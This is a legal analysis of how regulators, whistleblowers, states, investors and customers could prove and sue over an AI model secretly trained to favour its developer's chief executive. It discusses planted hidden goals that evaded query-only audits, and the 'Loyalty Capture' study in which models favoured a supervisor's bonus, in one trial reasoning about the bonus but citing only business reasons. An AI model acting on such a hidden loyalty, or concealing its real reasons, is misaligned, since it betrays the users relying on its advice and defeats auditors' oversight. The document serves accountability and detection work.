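| False Claims Act | Must be proved | Matters if the contract term is about design, as GSA's is | Must be proved, though reckless disregard is enough |

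What the FTC would have to prove depends on how the developer worded its claim. "Our model favours nobody" is false if the model favours somebody for any reason, but to show that "We have never trained our model to favour anybody" is false, the FTC would have to find out what happened during training.

In a civil case the plaintiff needs to show only that each point is more likely true than not.

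### Testing the model from outside

Most outsiders can examine a commercial model only by asking it questions, because they can't see its numerical settings, called weights, or the data the developer trained it on.

Anyone who can only query a model is at a serious disadvantage in finding a hidden loyalty. The Foundation for American Innovation describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. The teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only query the model failed. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also reports that planted loyalties have got past query-only audits. Passing such an audit is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden loyalty, though it might support the developer's claim that it acted in good faith.

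An investigator could also miss the loyalty by chance. If it affected one ordinary conversation in a thousand, an investigator who tried 500 random conversations would have a 61% chance of missing it completely, and would need about 3,000 to cut that chance to 5%. She would also have to recognise slightly bad advice. Suspecting a particular company would help a lot, because she could then rerun one negotiation with only the other company's name changed, but finding no difference would still be poor evidence that no loyalty existed.

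Before suing, a subscriber can do little more than run these tests. A large customer might negotiate a right to inspect the model, but few developers would willingly give a customer access to their weights. Federal agencies have much more power to gather evidence before a suit. The FTC and the Justice Department can issue civil investigative demands, which compel a company to produce documents or testimony, and the SEC can issue subpoenas.

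### Weights, training data and logs after a suit begins

Once a case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, private plaintiffs can ask for far more. Plaintiffs in copyright suits against AI developers have already tested how much they can ask for.

In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give news organisations 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). OpenAI had wanted to search the sample itself and hand over the conversations it found. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that satisfied the court on privacy: a sample instead of tens of billions of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the plaintiffs could use the logs.

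A sample that size would be very useful for detecting a rare loyalty. If one conversation in a thousand were affected, the sample would contain about 20,000 examples. But anonymising the logs could remove the names of people and companies, which an investigator needs to see whom the model was helping. The parties might have to replace each name with a code that kept the chief executive's interests identifiable.

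Courts have ordered developers to produce training data too. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that OpenAI had to produce a complete training dataset to a group of authors, under a security protocol. An order against Meta is closer to what a loyalty case would need. eDiscovery Today's *Request for AI Training Data* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs wanted to know how Meta had tried to stop its Llama models from reproducing copyrighted text. The judge ordered Meta to produce the datasets it had used in the later stages of training to shape the models' behaviour on intellectual property. A plaintiff could similarly ask for data that shaped how a model treats the chief executive, though that data is unlikely to be labelled as such.

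According to Sterne Kessler's *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation*, most inspection agreements follow the practice for source code and limit review to people with the highest level of confidential access. The same approach could work for model weights, with experts running tests on the developer's premises.

Evidence can disappear before anyone examines it, because developers delete old conversations and replace old models. Experts can't test a version that nobody kept. Companies must preserve relevant evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, but they may disagree about what that includes. OpenAI fought a May 2025 order to keep its user logs, saying it conflicted with the company's retention policies, and the court lifted the order that September (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*). A plaintiff in a loyalty case should demand early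 that the developer keep its logs and the weights of every version it sold.

### "Loyalty Capture" and the innocent explanation

Proof that a model favours the chief executive would not show that anyone intended it to. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) found that some models tend to favour the person they report to even when nobody has asked them to.

In an experiment with 5,757 successful trials, eight models from eight developers advised an invented company on its spending. The company's chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if annual operating income reached $9.8 million. In half of the trials, the forecast beat the target by $40,000. In the other half, it fell $30,000 short, so cutting a $75,000 research budget or postponing an $80,000 marketing campaign could secure the bonus. The models' standing instructions always required objectivity and differed only in two sentences,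 which said whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

When the bonus was at stake, models reporting to the chief executive increased their recommended cuts by 8.1% of the budget, or about $6,000 for the research programme. The increase was 3.5% for models reporting to the board and 4.3% for those reporting to the auditor. A decision about buying equipment, which could not affect the bonus, showed no detectable change.

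The gap between the chief executive and the auditor, which measures the effect of the reporting line itself, was 3.8 percentage points. This is suggestive but not strong evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6.5% of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5%. That probability fell below 5% when So and Imas combined the board and auditor trials. In a follow-up with four models, the prospect of a bonus also had a much larger effect when the bonus would go to the model's supervisor (12.2 points) than when it would go to another executive (4.2 points).

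Five of the eight models recommended significantly larger cuts when they reported to the chief executive and his bonus was at stake, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini did not. After pilot tests, So and Imas chose the eight to include some that seemed more responsive and some that seemed less responsive, so five in eight is not an estimate of how common the problem is. They also say their findings are about outputs, not intent.

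A defence lawyer could concede that the model favours the developer's chief executive and use this to argue that models defer to people in charge, so the bias proves nothing about her client. But So and Imas told the models whom they reported to, whereas a firm that uses a model to negotiate has no reason to tell the model that it reports to the developer's chief executive. An expert could test the lawyer's explanation by putting the chief executive and a stranger in the same role and swapping their names. If the bias follows his name into other companies' work, deference to a supervisor doesn't explain it.

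She could still argue that the loyalty arose by accident in training, as Grok 4's deference to Musk may have. Behavioural tests can't easily rule that out, but the training records might.

The defence works best for the stronger model that the developer keeps for itself. If the chief executive uses that model to prepare papers for his directors, he really is its supervisor, and *Loyalty Capture* would predict a bias in his favour.

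The research also gives developers less excuse for ignorance. So and Imas suggest a fairly simple check, which is to keep the task the same and change whether the supervisor stands to gain. They found that telling the models that the bonus was a conflict of interest and should not influence them reduced its effect by 81% in four models. A developer that knew this, ran no tests and still certified to an agency that its model favoured nobody would risk a finding of reckless disregard.

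### Tracing the training to a person

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend records that would greatly help identify who planted a loyalty. Developers would log every change to their training data and where the data came from. They would also record who approved each model for release, what tests it had passed and how they intended it to behave. More than one person would have to authorise important changes.

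These are proposals, and Banerjee and Aarne consider the field underdeveloped. A complete history of a model would include its weights at every step of training, which would take an enormous amount of storage. Repeating the training might not settle the matter, because it rarely produces exactly the same model twice.

They also think executives deserve particular scrutiny. A chief executive can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. The log might then show an engineer's name beside a change the chief executive had requested in person. If he had AI systems do the work, his instructions to them would be the best evidence, provided they had been kept.

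### When does an insider's knowledge count as the company's?

A company can know things only through people, so the law has to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. Courts answer this differently under the securities laws. Erickson (2024) notes in the Columbia Law Review that the Supreme Court has accepted that companies can be responsible for what their agents know, but has not said how to establish a company's own scienter.

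The Fifth Circuit generally requires a particular official who was responsible for the statement and knew it was false, and rejects what lawyers call collective scienter, according to Orrick's *Circuits Split on When to Impute Employees’ Knowledge to Corporation*. The Sixth Circuit also counts the knowledge of senior managers who tolerated a false statement they had not written, but not the knowledge of every employee. In a 2014 case quoted by JD Supra, it worried that a company could otherwise be liable because "a low-level employee, perhaps in another country", knew the truth.

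The Second Circuit, which covers New York, applied a similar limit in *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020). An investor sued over a surgical gown that had failed safety tests. In a separate consumer trial, three employees had testified that people at the company knew about the failures, and the jury had found that the company defrauded consumers. Midpage's *Jackson v. Abernathy* explains that the testimony wasn't enough because nothing connected those employees to what the company told investors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Second Circuit Opinion on Corporate Scienter in Securities Fraud Class Actions* (2020) points out that the court also refused to treat the consumer verdict as proof of scienter. So if the FTC proved that a developer had deceived its subscribers, investors could not rely on that result alone to prove scienter.

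Under these rules, most courts would probably not treat an engineer's knowledge as the company's if he planted the loyalty alone and had nothing to do with the company's denials. The denials would still be false, and the FTC could still act on them. Courts could treat the company as knowing about the loyalty once he confessed to a manager who helped to write or approve its public statements.

If the chief executive wrote or approved the denial, his knowledge counts as the company's under any of these tests, unless the company can rely on the adverse-interest exception. Under that exception, an agent's knowledge does not count as the company's if he was acting against the company and entirely for himself.

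The leading case on a chief executive accused of stealing from his own company involved ChinaCast, an education company. Its founder, Ron Chan, had allegedly moved $120 million of its money into outside accounts while assuring investors of its financial health. Under the adverse-interest exception, a company is generally not held responsible for what an employee knew while acting purely against its interests. The Ninth Circuit (2015) held that this exception did not block the investors' suit against ChinaCast, because they were innocent third parties who had relied on Chan's authority in good faith. The company had put him in a position of trust and controlled how closely he was supervised.

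A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *In re ChinaCast Education Corp. Securities Litigation*, argues that the decision punished the wrong people, because the shareholders who bear the cost of such a suit had already lost the stolen money. It favors deterring the managers who commit fraud and the directors who fail to stop it. It also notes that federal courts have applied the exception inconsistently.

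That criticism has less force in the test case. Chan emptied his company's accounts, whereas the chief executive here sold a popular product and the company kept the revenue. He served the company's interests as well as his own, so the exception might not apply even in a court that accepts it. The case is harder if he had no part in making the denial. Suppose his staff posted a false statement on the website, believing it was true, and he read it and did not correct it. The Sixth Circuit might count that as tolerating a misrepresentation, but the Fifth Circuit might disregard it.

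Courts also disagree about when a company is liable under the False Claims Act for a disloyal employee's fraud. The First Circuit held in *United States v. O'Connell* (1989) that a company can be liable for an agent who appeared to have its authority, even if it gained nothing from the fraud. The Fifth Circuit has required that the agent intended to benefit the company. A chief executive who planted the loyalty for himself but sought the government's contract to benefit the company would probably meet either test.

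### Getting past a motion to dismiss

Before discovery begins, the developer can ask the judge to dismiss the complaint. Rule 9(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone alleging fraud to state the particulars, usually who said what, when, where, and why it was false. The rule allows them to allege the defendant's knowledge in general terms.

A government lawyer with a False Claims Act case should be able to meet the rule in Version A. She can identify the official who signed the denial, the date, the tests that contradict it and the invoices that followed. Version C is harder because she has to specify the contract term the developer broke and the document that concealed the breach. The FTC may not have to meet the rule, because deception under Section 5 doesn't require intent. The Tenth Circuit has said the rule doesn't apply to such claims, although some trial judges in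 California have applied it.

Private investors face a stricter test. Since 1995, Congress has required their complaints to state specific facts that create a "strong inference" of scienter. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the inference of scienter must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation, so the judge must compare the two before the investors have seen any internal documents.

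*Loyalty Capture* could weaken a case most at this stage. Suppose investors' only evidence is a thousand test conversations showing that the model favours the chief executive. The developer replies that models pick up such leanings by accident, and cites published research. A judge could easily find the developer's explanation more convincing. The investors' case would be much stronger if they also had a message from the chief executive asking an engineer to make sure the model "looks after us".

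Plaintiffs could argue that a chief executive must know about his company's most important product. But the Second Circuit held in *Jackson* that calling a surgical gown a key product was not enough to infer what the company knew. It is much easier to believe that a chief executive knows his model's sales figures than that he knows about a rare bias in it.

Some courts are also wary of complaints that depend on a hired expert. Investors in the chipmaker NVIDIA used an outside firm's estimates to argue that the company had understated its sales to cryptocurrency miners. The Ninth Circuit let them proceed in 2023, partly because they had accounts from former employees. The Supreme Court agreed to review the use of such estimates, then dismissed the case in December 2024 without deciding it. The Ninth Circuit's approach to scienter remains controversial. In April 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce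 asked it to rehear a more recent decision in a brief for *Construction Laborers Pension Trust of Greater St. Louis v. Funko, Inc* (2026).

While a motion to dismiss is pending, the 1995 law freezes nearly all discovery, though the company must preserve relevant documents and data. Investors therefore need inside evidence before they can use discovery to get more, and they usually depend on a leak, a former employee or a government investigation for it. The "strong inference" rule does not apply to the SEC, which can also gather documents before it sues.

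### Which evidence would be most persuasive?

An internal message is likely to be the most valuable piece of evidence, because it can show both purpose and knowledge. Courts normally admit an employee's message about his work as evidence against his employer. But a careful chief executive would write nothing down, and attorney-client privilege may protect messages to the company's lawyers. If the company destroyed messages to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell jurors to presume that the messages were damaging.

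Training records are harder to read than behavioural tests, but they can be much stronger evidence that a loyalty was deliberate. A dataset with hundreds of examples in which the model protects one named man is unlikely to be an accident, though it would not show who asked for it. An engineer who built the dataset could explain that, but the developer's lawyer would then ask why he went along with it and what he hoped to gain by testifying. His account would be far stronger if the log showed that he had worked on the dataset on the relevant day.

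Behavioural tests would be most useful for showing jurors what the loyalty does. The judge would first have to admit expert testimony about them under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges may consider whether anyone has tested or peer-reviewed the method, its error rate, and how widely other experts accept it.

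No standard test for hidden loyalties exists, so the expert would have to measure her method's error rate herself. She could run the same negotiations on rival models that nobody suspects and report how often her method wrongly flagged them. She could also try it on research models with known loyalties and report how many it missed. She would need to choose her method in advance, repeat each test many times because a model's answers vary, and test the version the plaintiff bought.

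*Loyalty Capture*, by So and Imas, offers some guidance on what to measure. Its main score came from the dollar amounts that the models recommended, and two people who checked 100 trials agreed with it almost perfectly. AI judges agreed less well when they classified the models' reasoning. An expert could more easily defend a finding that the model's advice cost customers an average of 4% than a claim that the model "rationalised" its choice.

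Jurors might find the model's reasoning more gripping. In one trial that So and Imas reproduce, a model calculated in its reasoning that ending the research programme would earn the chief executive his bonus, and wrote that the bonus should not be the main reason for the decision. It then recommended ending the programme and gave him only business reasons. So and Imas warn that the difference between the reasoning and the recommendation does not establish deliberate concealment, even though it looks a lot like it. A judge might well let jurors see the reasoning only if the expert gave them the same warning.

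The developer would also want to know about the tests that found no favouritism. TagTeam's *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* reports that Midjourney, an image generator company sued for copyright infringement, could not make Disney reveal prompts that had failed to produce the images in Disney's complaint. A plaintiff in a loyalty case may not have the same protection once her expert testifies, because the expert's report must disclose the data the expert considered. If the expert tested 40 kinds of negotiation and found favouritism in two, the developer's lawyer will ask about the other 38.

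## Who could bring a case, and who could block it?

Federal agencies, states, whistleblowers, investors, customers and rival companies could all sue over a hidden loyalty. The federal agencies have the best means of finding evidence, but since June 2026 the president has been free to fire the leaders of the FTC and probably those of the SEC. Customers can sue without anyone's permission, but many have agreed not to sue in court. State attorneys general look like the most dependable plaintiffs, especially if the loyalty's beneficiary has allies in the federal government.

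| Plaintiff | Main law | What could stop the case | Can the president stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Section 5 of the FTC Act | Commissioners who choose not to sue | Yes, by firing commissioners |
| SEC | Securities laws | Commissioners who choose not to sue | Probably, in the same way |
| Justice Department | False Claims Act and criminal law | No federal contract, or a decision not to sue | Yes |
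| Relator | False Claims Act | Dismissal by the government, or earlier publicity | Yes, through the Justice Department |
| State attorney general | State consumer law | A federal statute that overrides state law | No |
| Investor | Rule 10b-5, Section 11 | No loss yet, or no inside evidence | No |
| Customer | State consumer law, contract law | An arbitration clause, or no measurable loss | No |
| Competitor | Lanham Act (false advertising) | No misleading advertisement, or no lost sales | No |

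### The FTC's investigation of AI companies

Only the FTC can enforce Section 5. A subscriber who thinks a developer broke it can complain to the agency but cannot sue under it.

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over the risks their technology may pose to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). It had opened the investigation that summer. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called the investigation the first major US regulatory action since reports of AI agents going rogue.

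The FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands on 14 October, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. A spokesperson confirmed the demands, but most of what is known about them comes from an unnamed source who spoke to Axios. In each demand, which is more than 50 pages long, the FTC asks for records of safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that the FTC also intends to question senior executives under oath. The FTC plans to send demands to other organisations later, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It does not appear to have announced charges against either company since.

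Nothing public suggests that the investigation concerns hidden loyalties. If the developer in the test case received a similar demand, it would have to hand over any marketing that denied a loyalty, but it might not have to hand over the evidence that the denial was false. The developer could argue that a loyalty working as its chief executive intended is not a "safety incident", so investigators would need to ask specifically about training that concerned named people or companies.

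### Who controls the federal enforcers?

When Congress set up the FTC in 1914, it let the president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, which left two Republicans. The termination letters said only that the fired commissioners' service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities", according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026).

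One of the two, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so he must be free to remove any official who uses that power. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, all of which the Court considers executive. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld the commissioners' protection from removal at will. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the Constitution says nothing specific about removal and that the majority had unsettled more than a century of practice.

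The Court decided only the FTC's case, and on the same day it upheld removal protections for the governors of the Federal Reserve. But CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members, overturning 90-year-old ruling* counts more than two dozen agencies with similar protections. The SEC's position is weaker than most, because its statute contains no such protection and courts have only assumed that one exists. The Justice Department has no such protection either, since the attorney general already serves at the president's pleasure.

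A president who controls these agencies won't necessarily use them to shield AI companies. The FTC opened its investigation even though Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force, although that group appears more interested in keeping American industry in the lead than in regulation, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

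An agency's failure to bring a case is the harder problem. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still impose procedural limits, such as requiring a supermajority of commissioners to approve an action. Such a rule couldn't make an agency sue the president's friends, though it might stop suits against his enemies. Courts are unlikely to help either, because they have generally presumed since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

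### How a relator sues for the government

The False Claims Act offers a partial answer, because an engineer who knows about the loyalty can start the government's case herself. Branch (2026), in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, an opinion for the Eleventh Circuit, sets out most of the procedure:

1. The relator files her complaint under seal and gives the government her evidence. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and judges often extend it, sometimes for years. The developer may not know that the suit exists.
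2. The Justice Department investigates and decides whether to join.
3. If it joins, it takes over the main responsibility for the case. If it declines, the relator can carry on alone in the government's name.
4. If the case succeeds, she receives part of the money.

The relator would receive 15% to 25% of the recovery if the government joined the case and 25% to 30% if it did not, plus legal costs, according to National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act* (2025). If the developer owed $60.3 million on a large defence contract, one of the outcomes calculated earlier for the test case, she would receive $9 million to $15 million with the government's help, or up to $18 million without it. If agencies had bought the model for a dollar each and the developer owed $286,220, she would receive at most about $86,000, and few lawyers would take a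 case about the inside of an AI model for a percentage of that.

The engineer who trained the loyalty is the most useful witness, but as a relator she may lose some or all of her share of the recovery. A court can reduce the share of a relator who planned and initiated the fraud, and a relator convicted for her part in it gets nothing. An engineer who followed the chief executive's orders could argue that the chief executive planned the fraud.

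A court must also normally dismiss a suit if a newspaper or a federal report has already disclosed the substance of the fraud, unless the relator is an "original source", roughly someone with independent knowledge that adds something material. An insider could probably meet that test, but a researcher who read about the loyalty and then confirmed it with her own experiments might not. The government can prevent the dismissal by opposing it.

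### The government's power to end the suit

The Justice Department can end a relator's case even after declining to join it. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the government may join later, if it shows good cause, and then seek dismissal over the relator's objection. Judges must grant that request in "all but the most exceptional cases".

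A recent decision suggests how little the government has to show to end a whistleblower's case. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, a company that ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She alleged that the trial data were unreliable and that the government had bought the vaccine because of them. The government declined to join her case, let it proceed for a time, then stepped in to end it. It argued that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden several agencies with requests for documents. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 13 November in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.* (Willett, 2026). Jackson cannot bring the claims again, though the government can.

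An administration that wanted to protect the test-case developer could give very similar reasons. It might say that agencies rely on the model, that a trial would expose classified uses, or that the suit conflicts with its policy on AI. A relator could reply that the government was protecting the beneficiary, and a judge might consider such a case exceptional. But the relator would need evidence of that motive, and the government would hold most of it.

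### The constitutional challenge

Companies that face these suits have also argued that the procedure itself is unconstitutional. Clarissa Zafirov, a Florida doctor, sued her employer and related companies in 2019, alleging that they sent Medicare false diagnosis codes. Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed the case in September 2024. She held that relators exercise enough federal authority to be officers of the United States, whom the Constitution requires the government to appoint.

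The Eleventh Circuit reversed that ruling on 1 September 2026. Branch reasoned that an officer holds a continuing position, whereas a relator's role lasts for one case, pays her only if she wins, and cannot pass to someone else. Four other appeals courts had already rejected the same challenge. The court sent two further arguments back to Judge Mizelle, that relators use executive power belonging only to the president and that the president cannot supervise them well enough to ensure the law is faithfully executed. In November the Eleventh Circuit relied on its ruling to send back another suit (Minsky, 2026, *11th Circ. Revives Fla. Small Biz Qui Tam After Key Ruling*).

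For now relators can sue, and more of them are doing so. National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* (2026) reports 980 new suits in fiscal year 2024 and nearly 1,300 the next year. It also describes appeals in the Third and Fifth Circuits over whether these suits are constitutional. The Third Circuit case involves the largest judgment ever in a suit the government had not joined, according to Crowell's *The Eleventh Circuit Overturns The Zafirov Decision On FCA Qui Tam Constitutionality* (2026), but the parties have gone to mediation. At least three Supreme Court justices have voiced doubts about relators.

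*Slaughter* probably makes those doubts more serious. The Court treated suing in the name of the United States as executive power that the president must control, and a relator sues in that name even though the president can't fire her. The best constitutional defense of these suits is that the president still controls them through the Justice Department, which can dismiss them. But a president could also use that power to protect an ally.

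### State attorneys general

State attorneys general don't work for the president, and most are elected. Every state has its own consumer-protection statute. Lawyers often call these statutes "little FTC Acts", because many copy Section 5 and some require judges to follow the FTC's interpretations. So much of the argument about express denials and half-truths would also apply in a state case.

States have begun using these laws against AI developers, starting with Florida on 1 June 2026. The complaint, Florida Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant alongside five OpenAI entities. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation under its deceptive practices statute. A state that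 sued the test-case developer could likewise name its chief executive, and would have a better reason to, since he is the one who benefits.

On 14 October, the day the FTC sent its demands, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Each state filed in its own courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*), although some news outlets described a single suit. The states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. According to the Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, the alleged design is a chatbot that is agreeable enough for users to trust it and then reinforces their delusions or helps them plan violence. The states also accuse the company of creating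 a public nuisance, and some say it collected children's data unlawfully.

They want civil penalties, damages and orders that would stop OpenAI making misleading claims about safety. Some want it to delete children's data, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) also lists demands that OpenAI give up profits made from young users who were harmed, and that it be banned from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. OpenAI responded that no system is perfect and that it had introduced protections for different age groups. No court appears to have ruled on the allegations yet.

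None of these suits is known to concern a hidden loyalty, but they are a useful template for one that does, because the states claim that a company advertised one kind of product and designed another. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reported that 42 attorneys general had complained to AI companies in December 2025 about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. If a model's tendency to flatter its users can be a consumer-protection matter, a case about a tendency to work against them should be easier to explain to a judge.

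The October plaintiffs include Republicans as well as a Democrat, and the Republicans sued even though a Republican president opposes slowing AI down. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said of federal legislation, "We are not going to hold our breath". A beneficiary with friends in several state capitals might discourage the attorneys general there from suing, but discouraging every state's attorney general would be very difficult.

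Congress could block state cases by passing a statute that overrode state law. The president cannot do so alone by executive order, although the Justice Department can ask courts to strike down particular state laws. A general ban on deceiving customers would be much harder to challenge than a statute written specifically for AI, because it also applies to other businesses, such as car dealers. State laws also leave a gap when the only customer is the federal government. Many states have their own versions of the False Claims Act, but these generally protect state or local money.

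### Customers, and the clause that keeps them out of court

Nearly every state also lets customers sue under its consumer statute, a right they don't have under Section 5. Some statutes set a minimum award, so a customer doesn't have to prove exactly how much she lost. The minimum is $50 in New York and $25 in Massachusetts, and judges in both states can award more for deliberate deception. If a million New York subscribers each won $50, the developer would owe $50 million.

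A subscriber who sues still has to show an injury. In *Small v. Lorillard Tobacco* (1999), New York smokers said they would never have bought cigarettes if the company hadn't hidden how addictive they were. The state's highest court rejected the claim because the smokers treated the deception itself as the injury. If the assistant gave the subscriber working code and good holiday plans, her claim could easily fail in the same way. She would do better to argue that an assistant with a hidden loyalty was worth less than the price she paid, and support this with evidence of what other buyers would pay.

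Most subscribers would never get that far. Many consumer contracts require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator and bar them from joining class actions. OpenAI's consumer terms have done both. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a California couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on a phone that AT&T had advertised as free. California's courts generally refused to enforce class-action bans in contracts like theirs, but the Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode that rule.

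*American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013) is even more damaging to a hidden-loyalty case. A restaurant owner complained about the card company's fees. He would have needed an expert study costing at least several hundred thousand dollars to prove his claim, and he could have recovered at most $38,549. The Court enforced his class waiver anyway. The gap between cost and recovery would be worse for a subscriber who pays $20 a month, because proving a loyalty that rarely affects the model's answers takes thousands of test conversations and probably access to the model's weights.

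Customers can fight back by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once. The company usually pays most of the fees, so it may prefer to settle. But arbitration is normally private, so a developer could settle with every claimant without the public learning about the hidden loyalty. Arbitration clauses don't bind public enforcers. The Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that an employee's agreement to arbitrate did not prevent a federal agency from suing over the same conduct, and states argue that the same rule applies to their attorneys general.

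A large firm is in a better position to sue. It may have negotiated its own contract, it can afford an expert, and it could have lost enough in a bad negotiation to justify a suit. It would sue for fraud or breach of contract, since some state consumer statutes cover only people who buy for personal use. The contract may limit damages to a year's fees, though courts often refuse to apply such limits to deliberate fraud.

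### Investors and competitors

No federal agency can dismiss a private securities suit. The obstacles come from the securities laws themselves, mainly the requirements that investors show a loss and present strong evidence of scienter before discovery. Mandatory arbitration may become another obstacle. In September 2025 the SEC said it would no longer hold up a public offering because the company's bylaws forced shareholders to arbitrate. A developer could try to use such a bylaw to prevent investors from suing as a class, if the state where it was incorporated allowed it.

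Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, the federal statute that PragerU used against YouTube. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court limited the Act's false-advertising claims to plaintiffs whose sales or reputation suffered because of the misrepresentation, which excludes ordinary consumers. A rival developer would qualify if it lost a bank's business to the test-case developer because of the false denial in Version A. In Version C there is no advertisement to challenge.

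A rival developer has engineers who know how to test a model, and plenty of money for lawyers. But suing would let the defendant demand evidence about the rival's own models, and So and Imas found unprompted bias towards supervisors in models from several developers. A company that wasn't confident about its own training records might quietly tell customers about its suspicions instead of suing.

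### What an insider gains and risks

Nearly all of these plaintiffs would benefit from a witness inside the company, and the law rewards some insiders much better than others. The SEC pays people whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million 10% to 30% of the money, and they can apply anonymously through a lawyer. The FTC has no comparable programme, so an engineer whose employer lied only to consumers, not to investors or the government, can expect no reward for reporting it.

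Protection against retaliation is just as uneven. The False Claims Act entitles a worker to reinstatement and double back pay if her employer punishes her for trying to stop a fraud on the government. According to Willett, she must show that she did something the Act protects, that her employer knew about it, and that it punished her for that reason. Ventavia dismissed Jackson on the day she contacted the Food and Drug Administration. Her retaliation claim still failed, because the trial judge found that she had not adequately alleged either a protected activity or the company's knowledge of one. If an engineer tells her manager only that the training is "unethical", her claim might fail for the same reasons. Her claim would be stronger if she said, preferably in writing, that the company is billing agencies for a model that breaks its contracts.

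Securities law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud to a supervisor. A separate statute also covers employees of private companies, but in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court held that it protects only people who have already reported to the SEC. An engineer at a privately owned developer who first reported a hidden loyalty internally could therefore lose her job before that protection began. Federal law does shield her from trade-secret claims if she gives documents confidentially to the government or her own lawyer to report a suspected crime.

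Congress does not appear to have passed any protection specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report AI-related violations of federal law or a company's failure to address a serious danger from AI. A false denial of a hidden loyalty would fit the first category, so the bill would protect an engineer who complained to her manager without first working out which agency to call. California's SB 53 already protects some staff, but mainly those who assess catastrophic risks.

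### If the beneficiary is in office

The test case assumes that the beneficiary runs an AI company. The Foundation for American Innovation thinks the executive branch has strong reason to look for a hidden loyalty to such a person. A company's secret influence over thousands of government computers would threaten the people in charge, and the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency and agencies' own testers could look for it. These testers and agencies have no similar reason to look for a loyalty to the president or his officials, and nobody outside the executive branch can check.

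The foundation adds that the executive has powerful ways to obtain such a loyalty, because it awards the contracts, licenses exports of advanced chips, enforces antitrust law and decides which products are secure enough for agencies to buy. It may not need to ask, since firms that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants. If a developer trained a model to protect the president without being asked, the loyalty would still be deliberate. The developer's denial to customers would be just as false, and a plaintiff wouldn't have to prove that the president knew about the loyalty.

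The argument is about testing models, but it applies at least as well to lawsuits. If the beneficiary were a senior official, the FTC, the SEC and the Justice Department would all answer to him or to his allies. A president could also pardon the people who arranged the loyalty. A relator could file suit, but the Justice Department could dismiss it. She also couldn't sue the official personally based on evidence the government already had, because the False Claims Act bars such suits against senior officials.

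An executive who is merely a friend of the administration would have less protection. To protect the executive, the president would have to decide that the friendship was worth the scandal and tolerate a model that might one day favour the executive over him. He might do so for a major donor, but probably not for an occasional White House guest.

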